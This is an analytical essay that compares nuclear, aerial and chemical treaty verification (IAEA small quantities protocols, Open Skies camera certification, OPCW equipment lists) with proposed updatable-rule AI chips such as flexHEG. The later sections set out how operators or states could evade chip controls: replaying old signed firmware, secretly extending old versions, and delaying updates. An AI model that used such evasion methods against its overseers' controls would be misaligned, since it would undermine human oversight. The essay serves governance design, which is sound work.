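If a verifier learns of a site just before its first visit, cancelling that visit can leave it with little information, as happened with a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the inspectors never went. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the IAEA admits that it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had followed the modified text, the IAEA would have had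 the location and early drawings from the time Iran decided to build the plant.

The bombing also gave Iran a better argument than it had in 2007. A government that expects air strikes has an obvious reason not to disclose the location and plans of a new plant years in advance, even if it trusts the inspectors. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The same worry could arise over data centres that a rival regards as military targets. A treaty might address this by restricting who sees early declarations, but that helps only if the parties believe the secretariat can keep them secret.

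Code 3.1 is now a small part of a larger dispute. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed sites, so they can't account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It stresses that Iran cannot amend or suspend its agreement unilaterally and that the modified text is a legal obligation. In September the European Union took the same position in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT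 Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran was developing new facilities without applying the modified text.

That month the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was based on a June 2025 finding of non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities, not on Code 3.1. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), an Iranian spokesman denies any non-compliance and blames the attacks for the loss of access. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that the Council will not act, because Russia and China can veto any action and have declared that the referral "lacks a legal basis".

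### A protocol that suspended its own checks

Most countries have no reactors and very little nuclear material, and full inspections there would waste the IAEA's time. In 1974 the IAEA therefore published a standard small quantities protocol, which a state can attach to its safeguards agreement. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed procedures as long as the state has no nuclear material in a facility and stays below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium.

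The suspended procedures included the state's first report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect. A state could therefore get the exemption by declaring that it had little material, and the exemption then removed the means of checking that declaration. The year-seven secretariat would make the same mistake if it exempted sites with old chips from inspection and relied on the operator to identify those sites.

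The director general pointed out the protocol's limitations in May 2005, and the Board agreed in September that it was a weakness. *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) contains the revised protocol.

| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | A state below the limits with no nuclear material in a facility | A state below the limits with no facility, built or planned |
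| First report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed |

The third row repeats the change to Code 3.1, so a state that kept the old protocol kept the old deadline too.

Under the revised text, small states are still exempt from most of the paperwork. For example, they can combine their reports on material into one annual report. But the Board restored the IAEA's ability to find out whether a state still qualifies for the exemption.

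### Twenty years of letters

From 20 September 2005, the Board approved only the revised text for new protocols. It could not rewrite the protocols already in force, because each is an agreement between the IAEA and one state. So it authorised the director general to exchange letters with every state concerned, and a protocol could not change until that state's government replied.

| Date | States with the original text in operation |
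|---|---|
| March 2009 | More than 60 |
| April 2022 | 26 |
| June 2025 | 13 |

The first figure comes from the legal adviser's statement, the second from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), and the third from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which counts another 86 states with the revised text. The number of holdouts fell by about three a year until 2022 and about four a year after that. A ten-year AI agreement that upgraded its members this way would probably end with some of them still on the first version.

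The IAEA can exert one form of pressure without anyone's consent, through the conclusion it publishes each year on whether nuclear material in each state has stayed in peaceful use. It now considers itself unable to draw a conclusion for states with the original protocol, partly because they have had so long to change. In 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol.

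Withholding a conclusion puts some pressure on a government that cares about its reputation, without accusing it of cheating. VCDNP warns that a state among the last to update may unintentionally signal that non-proliferation is a low priority for it. In June 2026 the EU and Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna cited the missing conclusions when they urged the remaining states to act. The pressure is weak on a government that doesn't mind going without a conclusion. An AI secretariat would have more influence if its yearly conclusion determined whether members got something they wanted, such as permission to import advanced chips.

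### Saudi Arabia's course

The Board approved the original protocol for Saudi Arabia in June 2005, a month after the director general had described the problem and three months before the Board stopped approving the old text. The Saudi exemption began only when the protocol took effect in January 2009, more than three years after the Board had called that text a weakness. A cut-off in an AI agreement should therefore apply to the date a state starts using a version, regardless of when it was approved.

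Saudi Arabia kept this protocol for about 15 years while it planned a nuclear power programme and built a small research reactor in Riyadh. It gave the protocol up in the year to June 2025. The protocol's exemption would soon have ended anyway, when the reactor received its fuel, but the IAEA got its normal inspection rights before the fuel arrived.

The next upgrade is the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared. It is also voluntary, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by June 2025. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again under the nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

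Saudi Arabia has not accepted the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that doesn't require it to do so, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). The agreement doesn't bar the kingdom from enriching uranium, and Congress has yet to approve it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is nevertheless satisfied with the inspection terms, as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*.

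Those terms allow visits at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. The short notice is stricter than most states accept, but fast access to declared sites would not have uncovered Fordow before 2009. A state that negotiates its own mix of rules can accept the checks that matter least to it, and outsiders then struggle to tell whether the result is stronger or weaker than the standard text.

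### The case for consent and the case against

The IAEA's authority over a state depends on that state's consent. As the legal adviser pointed out in 2009, the IAEA's Statute doesn't require members to accept safeguards. If a majority of the Board could tighten a state's obligations after it had signed, some governments would refuse to sign, and others might leave. The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Consent also protects a state from rivals who might use an upgrade to collect intelligence. Some treaties extend this protection to the inspectors' equipment by requiring every party to approve it.

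Letting states keep an older text leaves the weakest text available to the governments that most want it. Suppose 100 states hold an old text and two of them are hiding something. If a quarter of the remaining honest states upgrade each year and the two dishonest states never do, about ten honest states will still hold the old text after eight years. The chance that a given holdout is hiding something will have risen from 2% to about 17%. That is a good reason to watch holdouts more closely, but treating them all as suspects would be unfair, because about five in six are just slow to upgrade.

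The consent rule also applies to a state that wants to return to an older text. Just as the IAEA needs each government's agreement to replace an old protocol, Iran needed the IAEA's agreement to drop the modified Code 3.1. A state that has accepted a stricter text therefore cannot legally return to the older one on its own. In practice, though, the IAEA had no means of making Iran send its drawings. An AMD chip that enforces a minimum version can block old firmware from starting, while a legal obligation only gives other states grounds to object.

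The Security Council can override a refusal, as it did in 2010, when Russia and China both voted for resolution 1929. In 2026 they opposed the referral. In an agreement between the United States and China, both main inspected parties would have a veto in the Council, so neither could expect it to force an upgrade on the other. Each has the most influence over the other before the agreement takes effect, when it can still refuse to sign unless the text sets an expiry date for the first version.

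## Open Skies and chemical weapons inspections: equipment every party must approve

A state that accepts the current legal text can still object to the inspectors' equipment. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft, any government that helped to test a new camera could block its use by refusing to sign the test report. The Chemical Weapons Convention is less strict, because its members approve types of equipment as a group and the inspectors then choose the models.

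A state can use a veto over equipment to protect unrelated secrets, or to keep inspectors on instruments that it has learned to defeat.

### A limit on how much a camera may show

States signed the Open Skies treaty in March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that its members, who eventually numbered 34, had made 1,500 flights by October 2019. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice and could photograph any part of the observed state's territory, including military bases.

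The text, available in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), allows four kinds of sensor, all of which must be commercially available to every member. It limits the ground resolution of each, meaning the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate:

| Sensor | Best resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Optical and video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm |
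| Imaging radar | 3 m |

At a resolution of 30 cm, an observer can detect a tank but can't make out its antenna, according to *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019). This limit restricts how much inspectors may learn. An AI agreement would probably need a similar limit, along with a minimum that verifiers must be able to learn.

Resolution depends on height as well as on the camera. For a digital camera, the width of ground that each light-sensitive element records is approximately

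r = p × h / f

where p is the width of the element, h the height of the aircraft and f the focal length of the lens. The cameras that Germany bought for its new aircraft have elements 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses of up to 90 mm. With the longest lens, the formula gives 30 cm at 5,870 metres, the greatest height at which Germany planned to use them. At 1,550 metres the same camera would record 8 cm and break the treaty. The parties therefore set a minimum height for each camera, and officials from the observed state fly on the aircraft to check it.

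A government that fears hidden equipment in a foreign aircraft can insist on supplying its own aircraft. It must then equip the aircraft with sensors that have the full capability the treaty allows. The observing state may inspect the sensors before the flight and have them tested over a target of known size. If an AI agreement let operators supply the measuring devices, the secretariat would need a similar right to test them with known inputs.

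### Two rounds of approval

A new kind of camera needed approval twice. First, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which includes every treaty member, had to adopt technical rules for it by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection. These rules didn't count as treaty amendments, so national parliaments didn't have to ratify them.

The parties then had to certify each type of aircraft with its particular set of sensors. Annex D, in Likumi.lv's *Treaty on Open Skies*, sets out the procedure:

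1. The owner announces a seven-day test period at least 60 days ahead, and sends a description of each sensor at least 14 days ahead.
2. Other states send up to 40 inspectors in total, with no more than four from any one state. They examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods.
3. The aircraft flies over a target of black and white bars. The narrowest bar that the inspectors can distinguish gives the camera's resolution, which they use to calculate its minimum height.
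4. The participating states write a joint report. If they can't agree on it, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do.

Only a state that sends inspectors can reject the report and so block the aircraft. Annex D doesn't require it to give a reason.

Unanimity becomes harder to reach as more states have to agree. If each of 23 participating states has an independent 2% chance of objecting, there is a 63% chance that none of them objects. With all 34 members, the chance falls to 50%.

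When members can't agree on how to share out flights for the coming year, the treaty keeps the previous year's shares. A deadlock over a new camera also preserves the legacy option, because the owner can't use the new camera and older ones stay certified.

Open Skies certification covers only one example of each aircraft type and sensor set. A member that later suspects a substitution can ask for a demonstration flight. A secretariat that approved a sample chip would also need to check that the thousands of chips in the racks match it.

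### From film to digital

The treaty named black-and-white film as the recording medium for optical cameras. OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a speech by the head of the working group on sensors, says that members were still using film and 1960s camera technology in 2005. The change to digital took another nine years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The working group on sensors stops meeting |
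| 2000 | A German company presents a large digital camera for aerial mapping |
| 2005 | The working group resumes |
| 2006 | Intensive work on digital cameras begins |
| 2010 | The commission adopts rules for digital cameras |
| 2013 | Russia presents the first digital system for certification |
| July 2014 | Russia uses it on a treaty flight |

The treaty had not taken effect for most of the working group's long break, which helps explain the break. When the group resumed in 2005, three of the commission's technical decisions, on video, infrared sensors and recording media, were due to expire at the end of that year. The members had to rewrite them or lose them. The speech doesn't say that the expiry dates caused the group to resume, but they gave it a reason to start work.

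The treaty's wording also made it harder to admit digital cameras. The commission could update the kinds of sensor by consensus, but the clause that required film was not on the list of things it could change without an amendment. Probably for that reason, the commission admitted digital cameras as video sensors, which did not have to use film. TLS 1.3 similarly uses an old version number to get past old middleboxes.

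Engineering problems caused some of the delay. Both sides can watch a film camera's single negative being developed, but an operator can copy a digital file without leaving a trace. The members therefore had to agree on how to process and copy the images, erase the raw data and prove they had erased it. They questioned seven manufacturers and held test flights and workshops before adopting the rules.

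By 2010 Kodak had discontinued two of the three films it made for Open Skies. OSCE's *Final Document of the Second Review Conference* (2010) warned that the remaining film would become scarce and expensive, and promised to help members buy and certify digital sensors within three years. The dwindling supply gave members a reason to switch. Parties to an AI agreement may have no such reason, since a data centre can keep producing reports in an old format at almost no cost.

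Even after the rules were in place, cost delayed many members more than objections did. The United States had urged others to switch to digital cameras since 2005 but didn't sign a contract for its own until February 2016. It expected to certify them in late 2020 or early 2021, but by then it was leaving the treaty.

### The disputes over Russia's cameras

Russia switched to a digital camera first, and the United States took eight months to sign the camera's certificate. Spitzer attributes the delay to US agencies that were suspicious of how much the camera could collect. TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported in June 2014 that all 34 members had approved the camera for Russia's An-30B aircraft.

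The argument that prevailed in Washington was that 30 cm imagery from a digital camera is equivalent to 30 cm imagery from film. The two are equivalent in resolution, but the new cameras also recorded colour and near-infrared light, and analysts could process the files by computer. Near-infrared images can reveal camouflage made of cut branches, because dying leaves reflect near-infrared light differently. A state could reasonably object that the new camera would collect more information than the old one, although both met the same resolution limit.

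US military leaders disagreed about how much this mattered. The Stimson Center quotes Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, calling the treaty "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability". According to the Federation of American Scientists, an Air Force general told Congress that the flights were a security problem for US nuclear forces, and a Navy admiral told it they were not. The Congressional Research Service says commercial satellites already took sharper pictures than the treaty allowed. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* argues that Russia was following the rules and had simply deployed the technology first.

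The dispute was worse because only Russia had digital cameras at the time, so the United States could delay their approval without holding back any equipment of its own. An AI agreement could reduce this temptation by having both sides start using a new device on the same day.

In February 2016 Russia submitted data for the digital camera on a second aircraft, the Tu-154. This opened a review of at least 120 days, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*, and the members approved the camera later that year. In September 2018 Russia presented a third aircraft, the Tu-214ON. The War Zone's *Russia's New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit* notes that it carried the same cameras as the Tu-154 and that Russia had long since dropped a plan to add radar.

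Twenty-three states took part in the test, and all but the United States signed the report on 11 September. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the US delegation gave no reason and that a Russian official called the refusal a breach of the treaty. A week later, a US official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States signed on 24 September according to Reif, or 26 September according to Spitzer.

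Nobody has shown that the United States acted in bad faith in either case. The first delay came from a specific worry about a new kind of sensor. The second is harder to explain on technical grounds, because the United States had approved the same cameras two years earlier. It looks more like political pressure, but it lasted only two weeks. It stopped no flights, because a separate dispute had already halted all flights that year.

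In that dispute, Georgia refused Russian flights because Russia would not allow flights near the border of Abkhazia, a breakaway region that Russia recognises as a state and Georgia claims. Soon after the commission adopted the digital rules, an argument between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join the treaty had paralysed it from January 2011 to July 2012. In both cases, governments used the need for agreement as leverage in disputes over territory or recognition that were unrelated to the cameras.

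A treaty could make such vetoes harder to use by requiring the objecting state to give a technical reason within a fixed period and propose a test that would settle the objection. A government with a real worry about a sensor could usually do both, but some would find it difficult because explaining what the sensor might reveal can itself reveal what they are hiding. The secretariat could let those governments explain in confidence to a small technical panel.

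### Two withdrawals

The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 May 2020 and left six months later. Its stated reasons were mainly about access. For example, Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km and closed a strip along its border with Georgia's breakaway regions. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin.

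Russia then worried that pictures of its territory would reach the United States, because the treaty entitled every member to copies from any flight and US allies were still members. Graef describes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* how Russia demanded written promises that the other members would not pass data to the United States and would allow flights over US bases on their territory. In December 2020, Russia gave them until 1 January to accept. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking.

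Russia left the Open Skies Treaty on 18 December 2021. *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) says that US participation had been a major argument for joining. The 32 remaining members promised to continue, but almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus.

The camera disputes didn't end the treaty, and better rules for approving cameras wouldn't have saved it. Its last years show that a dissatisfied government has options besides vetoing equipment. Even if an AI agreement made it impossible to block a new device, a government that strongly objected could still restrict access or leave. Russia's demand also suggests that members should agree at the start on what happens to shared inspection data when one of them leaves.

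### The chemical inspectors' list

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under it. Under the convention's verification rules (acts.co.za, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), an inspected state may not restrict approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary for an inspection, provided the equipment meets certain conditions.

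The Secretariat drafts the list of inspection equipment, and the conference of all member states approves it. The conference tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, so no single state has a veto. The list gives types of equipment, such as "instant camera (film or digital imaging)", with technical requirements for each. The Secretariat picks the models and notifies member states before using them.

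This makes replacing a model quick. OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) gives the date of each notice and the date when inspectors could begin using the item:

| Item | Notice | First permitted use | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell notebook computer | 17 February 2011 | 19 March 2011 | 30 |
| GoPro video camera | 13 June 2013 | 14 July 2013 | 31 |
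| Nikon digital camera | 19 February 2014 | 18 March 2014 | 27 |

The Secretariat can also stop using an item without asking anyone. By 2016 it had given up its Polaroid cameras and 8 mm camcorders. The inspectors bring their own equipment, so a state with outdated equipment can't use that as a reason to ask for an older model. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the notice of each inspection lists the approved equipment the team will bring.

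Well before inspectors bring an item of equipment into a country, the inspected state should have a chance to examine it and learn how they use it. If the Secretariat denies it that chance, the state may refuse the item. The state may also check equipment on arrival and exclude anything that doesn't match its approved description or lacks the Secretariat's authentication. These rights protect the state from unexpected equipment, but they don't let it reject a properly approved item just because the item works well.

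The comparison is somewhat unfair to Open Skies, because a new notebook computer worries a government less than a new aerial camera does. But the OPCW's division of labour would suit an AI agreement. The parties could approve what a type of device may measure and reveal, and the secretariat could choose and replace the specific device models. A state would then have to raise most of its objections once, when the parties approved the type.

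The voting rule is harder to copy. Among more than 190 members, a two-thirds majority can overrule one state, but in an agreement between the United States and China it would require both. The two countries would need a neutral panel to decide disputes, or a rule that approves a device automatically unless it fails an agreed test.

### An instrument that reports only listed chemicals

A chemical company may reasonably fear that inspectors will learn its recipes when they analyse a sample. To guard against this, the OPCW can run its main instrument for on-site analysis in a restricted mode, often called blinded mode.

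The instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph carries the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different substances leave the tube at different times. The mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of each substance into charged fragments and measures their masses. The resulting pattern, or spectrum, is usually distinctive enough for software to identify the substance from a library of known spectra.

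In open mode, the inspectors see the spectrum of everything in the sample. In restricted mode, the software shows them only the matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention. If S is the set of substances in the sample and L is the set in the library, the inspectors see at most

S ∩ L

the substances that belong to both. A plant that makes a secret but lawful pesticide can therefore show that its sample contains no listed nerve agent without revealing the pesticide's ingredients.

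A new chemical weapon that isn't in an instrument's library produces the same result as a clean sample. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not then on the convention's lists of chemicals. The members agreed in November 2019 to add several groups of these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Until then, an instrument whose library held only the listed chemicals would not have reported the agent in a sample.

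Restricted mode also keeps inspectors from using their own judgement. In open mode, an experienced chemist might notice an unknown substance whose fragments resemble those of a nerve agent. A host could exploit the restriction by mixing in substances that distort the spectrum of a listed chemical until the software no longer finds a match, and the inspectors could not see the spectrum to question it. They could ask to send the sample to outside laboratories, but that would revive the company's original fear.

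The proposed neutral data centre for AI verification would have the same weakness, because inspectors there would see only the results of agreed tests. If the parties fixed the tests in year one, a training method invented in year five might pass them all. A state with a veto over new tests could block any that would detect a method it had developed.

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approves additions to its library of spectra, and 28 votes are enough. Two rival states would again need a neutral panel for such approvals. They could also let the program report an additional fact, for example the share of a training run's computation that none of its tests identifies. A high share would give the secretariat grounds to ask for a closer look, though it wouldn't prove a violation or reveal the method.

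## Proposed AI chips with updatable rules: who signs, what expires, what can be undone

Under Open Skies, a member could keep using an old camera after the others had approved a new one. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that would remove this choice. Each chip would stop working unless its owner installed the current rules, and several governments would have to sign every change to the rules. The most detailed plans are for flexHEG, a proposed secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip. In April 2026, Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

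### From licences to updatable rules

The idea of AI chips with updatable rules grew out of export controls. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a form of offline licensing, in which an AI chip halts unless its owner supplies a current licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that gives the chip's ID, a licence number and the amount of use allowed. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, or about six days at 2 GHz. The chip records the number of each licence it uses and then accepts only higher numbers, so the owner can't use a licence twice.

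A few months later, a memo on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) outlined a more flexible system. A secure processor would check whether the AI chip's work followed a set of rules, and several parties would renew its firmware through regular broadcasts.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports on flexHEG, proposes putting a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. A sealed enclosure would protect both chips, and opening it would wipe their secret keys. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the AI chip has done. It could also enforce rules by blocking the AI chip, for example if the owner goes three months without installing an update.

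Upgrades are much simpler if the guarantee processor only makes statements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second report, points out that owners could then update when they liked, because each statement would show which rules it was made under. A verifier could set a minimum version and reject statements made under older rules. If the processor has to enforce the rules, voluntary updates are not enough, because an owner could avoid a new restriction by not installing the update.

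The third report considers which kind of agreement would last longer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival states that could each break an agreement and race to build the most powerful AI. Let W be the value of winning the race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let d be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and p the probability that the first state to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement first if

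W × (1 − d) × p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as p is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect p to be higher when chips enforce the rules. A state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could build a lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. A state that kept its chips on old, looser rules after its rivals had moved to stricter ones would gain a similar lead, so the update rules affect whether the agreement is stable.

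### What the signature check leaves out

In the technical report, the guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if k of n named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this check:

1. Compute the hash of the firmware file.
2. Go through the signatures, skipping any from a party that is not on the list or that the program has already counted.
3. Check each remaining signature against that party's public key.
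4. Accept the firmware once k signatures have passed, and reject it if the signatures run out first.

None of these steps checks the version number. Suppose five states are on the list and any three can approve an update. In year two they sign version 1, and in year five they sign version 2, which fixes a flaw in version 1. In year seven an operator submits version 1 again with its original signatures. The file has the same hash and the signatures are still valid, so the program accepts it. On its own, this check accepts any earlier firmware that three states on the current list have signed.

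The states could cancel the old signatures by replacing their signing keys. But if all five had signed version 1, they would have to replace three keys to leave fewer than three old signatures valid.

In the same report, Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection, in addition to this check, among the features that a guarantee processor should have. With rollback protection, a device compares the firmware's version number with a minimum in secure memory. The version number has to be part of the signed file, or an operator could put a new number on old firmware.

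Rollback protection still leaves a gap, which Petrie pointed out in 2024. Suppose some chips have a stored minimum of version 5, version 7 has a flaw, and version 8 fixes it. A chip that has installed version 8 and raised its minimum can't go back to version 7. But a chip still on version 5 can install version 7, even years later, because it is an upgrade. A flawed release therefore remains useful to an attacker until every chip has moved past it.

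Petrie proposes that owners raise the stored minimum when they install a fix, and that each chip report the minimum in its attestation. A secretariat would need this report from every chip in its registry, because a few chips left on version 5 could be enough for an attack.

### Licences that name a minimum version

The technical report also combines updates with licences, each of which would specify a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip if its firmware was older than that version or its licence had expired. Operators could deliver the licences by any route, including a one-way data link, so the scheme would also work in a data centre with no internet connection.

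The length of a licence limits how long an operator can ignore a change. With three-month licences, an operator that renews just before the minimum version rises can stay on the old rules for three more months. If the rules changed once a year, these delays could total 30 months over a ten-year agreement, or a quarter of its length. Weekly licences would cut the total to ten weeks but would be more work for everyone.

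Memory may also limit how often a chip can take a new licence. In his 2024 design, Petrie suggests recording used licences in memory that can only be written once, and estimates that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 spare bits would last ten years only if each licence lasted at least 36 days. Designers of new chips could avoid this limit by adding more memory.

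Measuring a licence in clock cycles gives the operator another way to delay. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could leave chips idle and save the unused allowance for later. A saved licence could also name an old minimum version, which would make it a legacy option. A calendar expiry date prevents this if the chip has a clock that the operator can't slow down or reset.

The comparison between the two version numbers also has to run somewhere old firmware can't reach, such as in permanent startup code or separate hardware. This would avoid the weakness of AMD's first attestation design.

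In a system like this, the parties that sign licences have most of the power. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, locates governing authority in the licence-signing key. It therefore adds a cap on use that the hardware enforces whatever the licence allows.

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states. No state could then shut down another's chips unless all the others also refused to license them. But a government could license its own operators' chips with a low minimum version, letting them keep the old rules. One way to avoid this is to let any state issue the licence but require several to sign the minimum version.

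### Firmware that expires

The third report proposes an expiry date for the firmware itself. Every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would have to sign each new version. A bloc of smaller states could act as one approver. Each version would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, or perhaps one month at first while engineers were still finding bugs. The chip would then lock unless its owner had installed a newer version.

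If the approvers couldn't agree on the next version, every chip would lock at the end of the period. A government that had found a way around the system on its own chips could then disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

Extensions keep the chips running, but they also keep the old version in use. Suppose one approver knows how to defeat version 1 and vetoes version 2 at the start of year five. The others can either let all their chips lock or extend version 1. They will probably extend it, and they could do so 20 times before the end of year nine. Expiry therefore removes a version only when the parties have agreed to replace it.

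Requiring different numbers of signatures for different changes would reduce this problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for a whole new system, but fewer signatures for changing a setting within an agreed range. A treaty could also let a smaller group approve security fixes. The parties would then need a way to check that a fix adds no new restriction, and a government could delay a fix by claiming that it adds one.

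Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. They argue that if advanced AI could endanger everyone, it may be reasonable for development to stop when a major state objects. This would be easier to accept if only research chips stopped, while chips running existing services continued under limited rules. The halt would also put pressure on the vetoing state, unless its own chips were no longer controlled by the system.

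### Three ways to stay on the old rules

The approvers might all sign a stricter version, and a few of them might then secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in some of their data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies, each with a weakness.

One option is to require more signatures for an extension, but then fewer states are needed to block it. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could refuse to extend until the third gave them what they wanted.

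Chips could also report which version they are running and block any return to an older one. The reports would expose an old version at any site the verifier knows about. A government could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre.

A third remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and refuse to sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Each government would presumably keep the processor in its own building and could try to extract the key, which would be far more valuable than the key of any single AI chip. According to the technical report, a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

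A simpler tactic is to delay updating. If updates are voluntary and chips can't return to older versions, a government can wait to install stricter rules until its rivals have installed them. For a time, only that government can break the new rules. Engineers normally advise owners to install updates promptly and block rollback, but here a state that follows this advice is at a disadvantage.

An expiry date limits the delay to the remaining life of the old version. The parties could reduce the advantage further by installing the new rules early and activating them everywhere on the same day, as RFC 7507 recommends for large websites. But this wouldn't suit an urgent security fix, because every chip would keep the flaw until the activation date.

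Claims of lost chips are harder to deal with because some will be true. Aarne and Petrie suggest licensing each device separately, so the authorities can show they have stopped licensing the missing chips. This could rebuild trust after a genuine loss. The missing chips would still run until their last licences expired, or indefinitely if the government had disabled their guarantee processors. Individual licences would also let a government switch off the chips of a company it disliked.

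### How many signatures to require

Aarne and Petrie don't calculate how the thresholds for updates and extensions interact, but the arithmetic below follows from their rules.

Suppose there are n approvers, an update needs u signatures and an extension of the old version needs e. If the approvers sign both, they produce at least u + e signatures. Since there are only n approvers, the number that must have signed both is at least

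u + e − n

Blocking an extension takes n − e + 1 refusals, which leaves fewer than e approvers. Blocking an update takes n − u + 1. Aarne and Petrie say it takes n − k votes to block a rule that requires k of n, but this is one too few. If a rule needs four votes out of five, one refusal leaves four votes and the rule still passes.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures for an update (u) | Signatures for an extension (e) | Fewest that must sign both | Fewest that can block an extension | Fewest that can block an update |
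|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When all five approvers must sign an update, requiring three signatures to extend the old version gives the best balance. Two dishonest governments cannot extend it in secret or block an open extension. But a single government can still veto every update.

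Lowering the update threshold to four removes that veto, but it also makes a secret extension easier. The fifth approver never signed the update, so it can sign the extension without contradicting itself, and only two others have to act dishonestly.

With only two approvers, either state can secretly keep the old version if one signature is enough for an extension. If both must sign, either can shut down all the chips by refusing. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need at least one more approver. With three approvers and two signatures required for an extension, one dishonest government couldn't keep the old version or shut down the chips alone, but it would have a strong reason to pressure the third approver.

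The formulas count approvers as if they acted independently. If three of the five are close allies, they can extend a version in secret or block an extension together, so in practice the other two have little protection.

A low update threshold also carries a larger risk. According to Petrie and Aarne, an update could change which parties approve later updates. If any update needed only three of five signatures, three states could remove the other two from the list of approvers. Changes to that list should therefore need every approver's signature, whatever the threshold for other updates.

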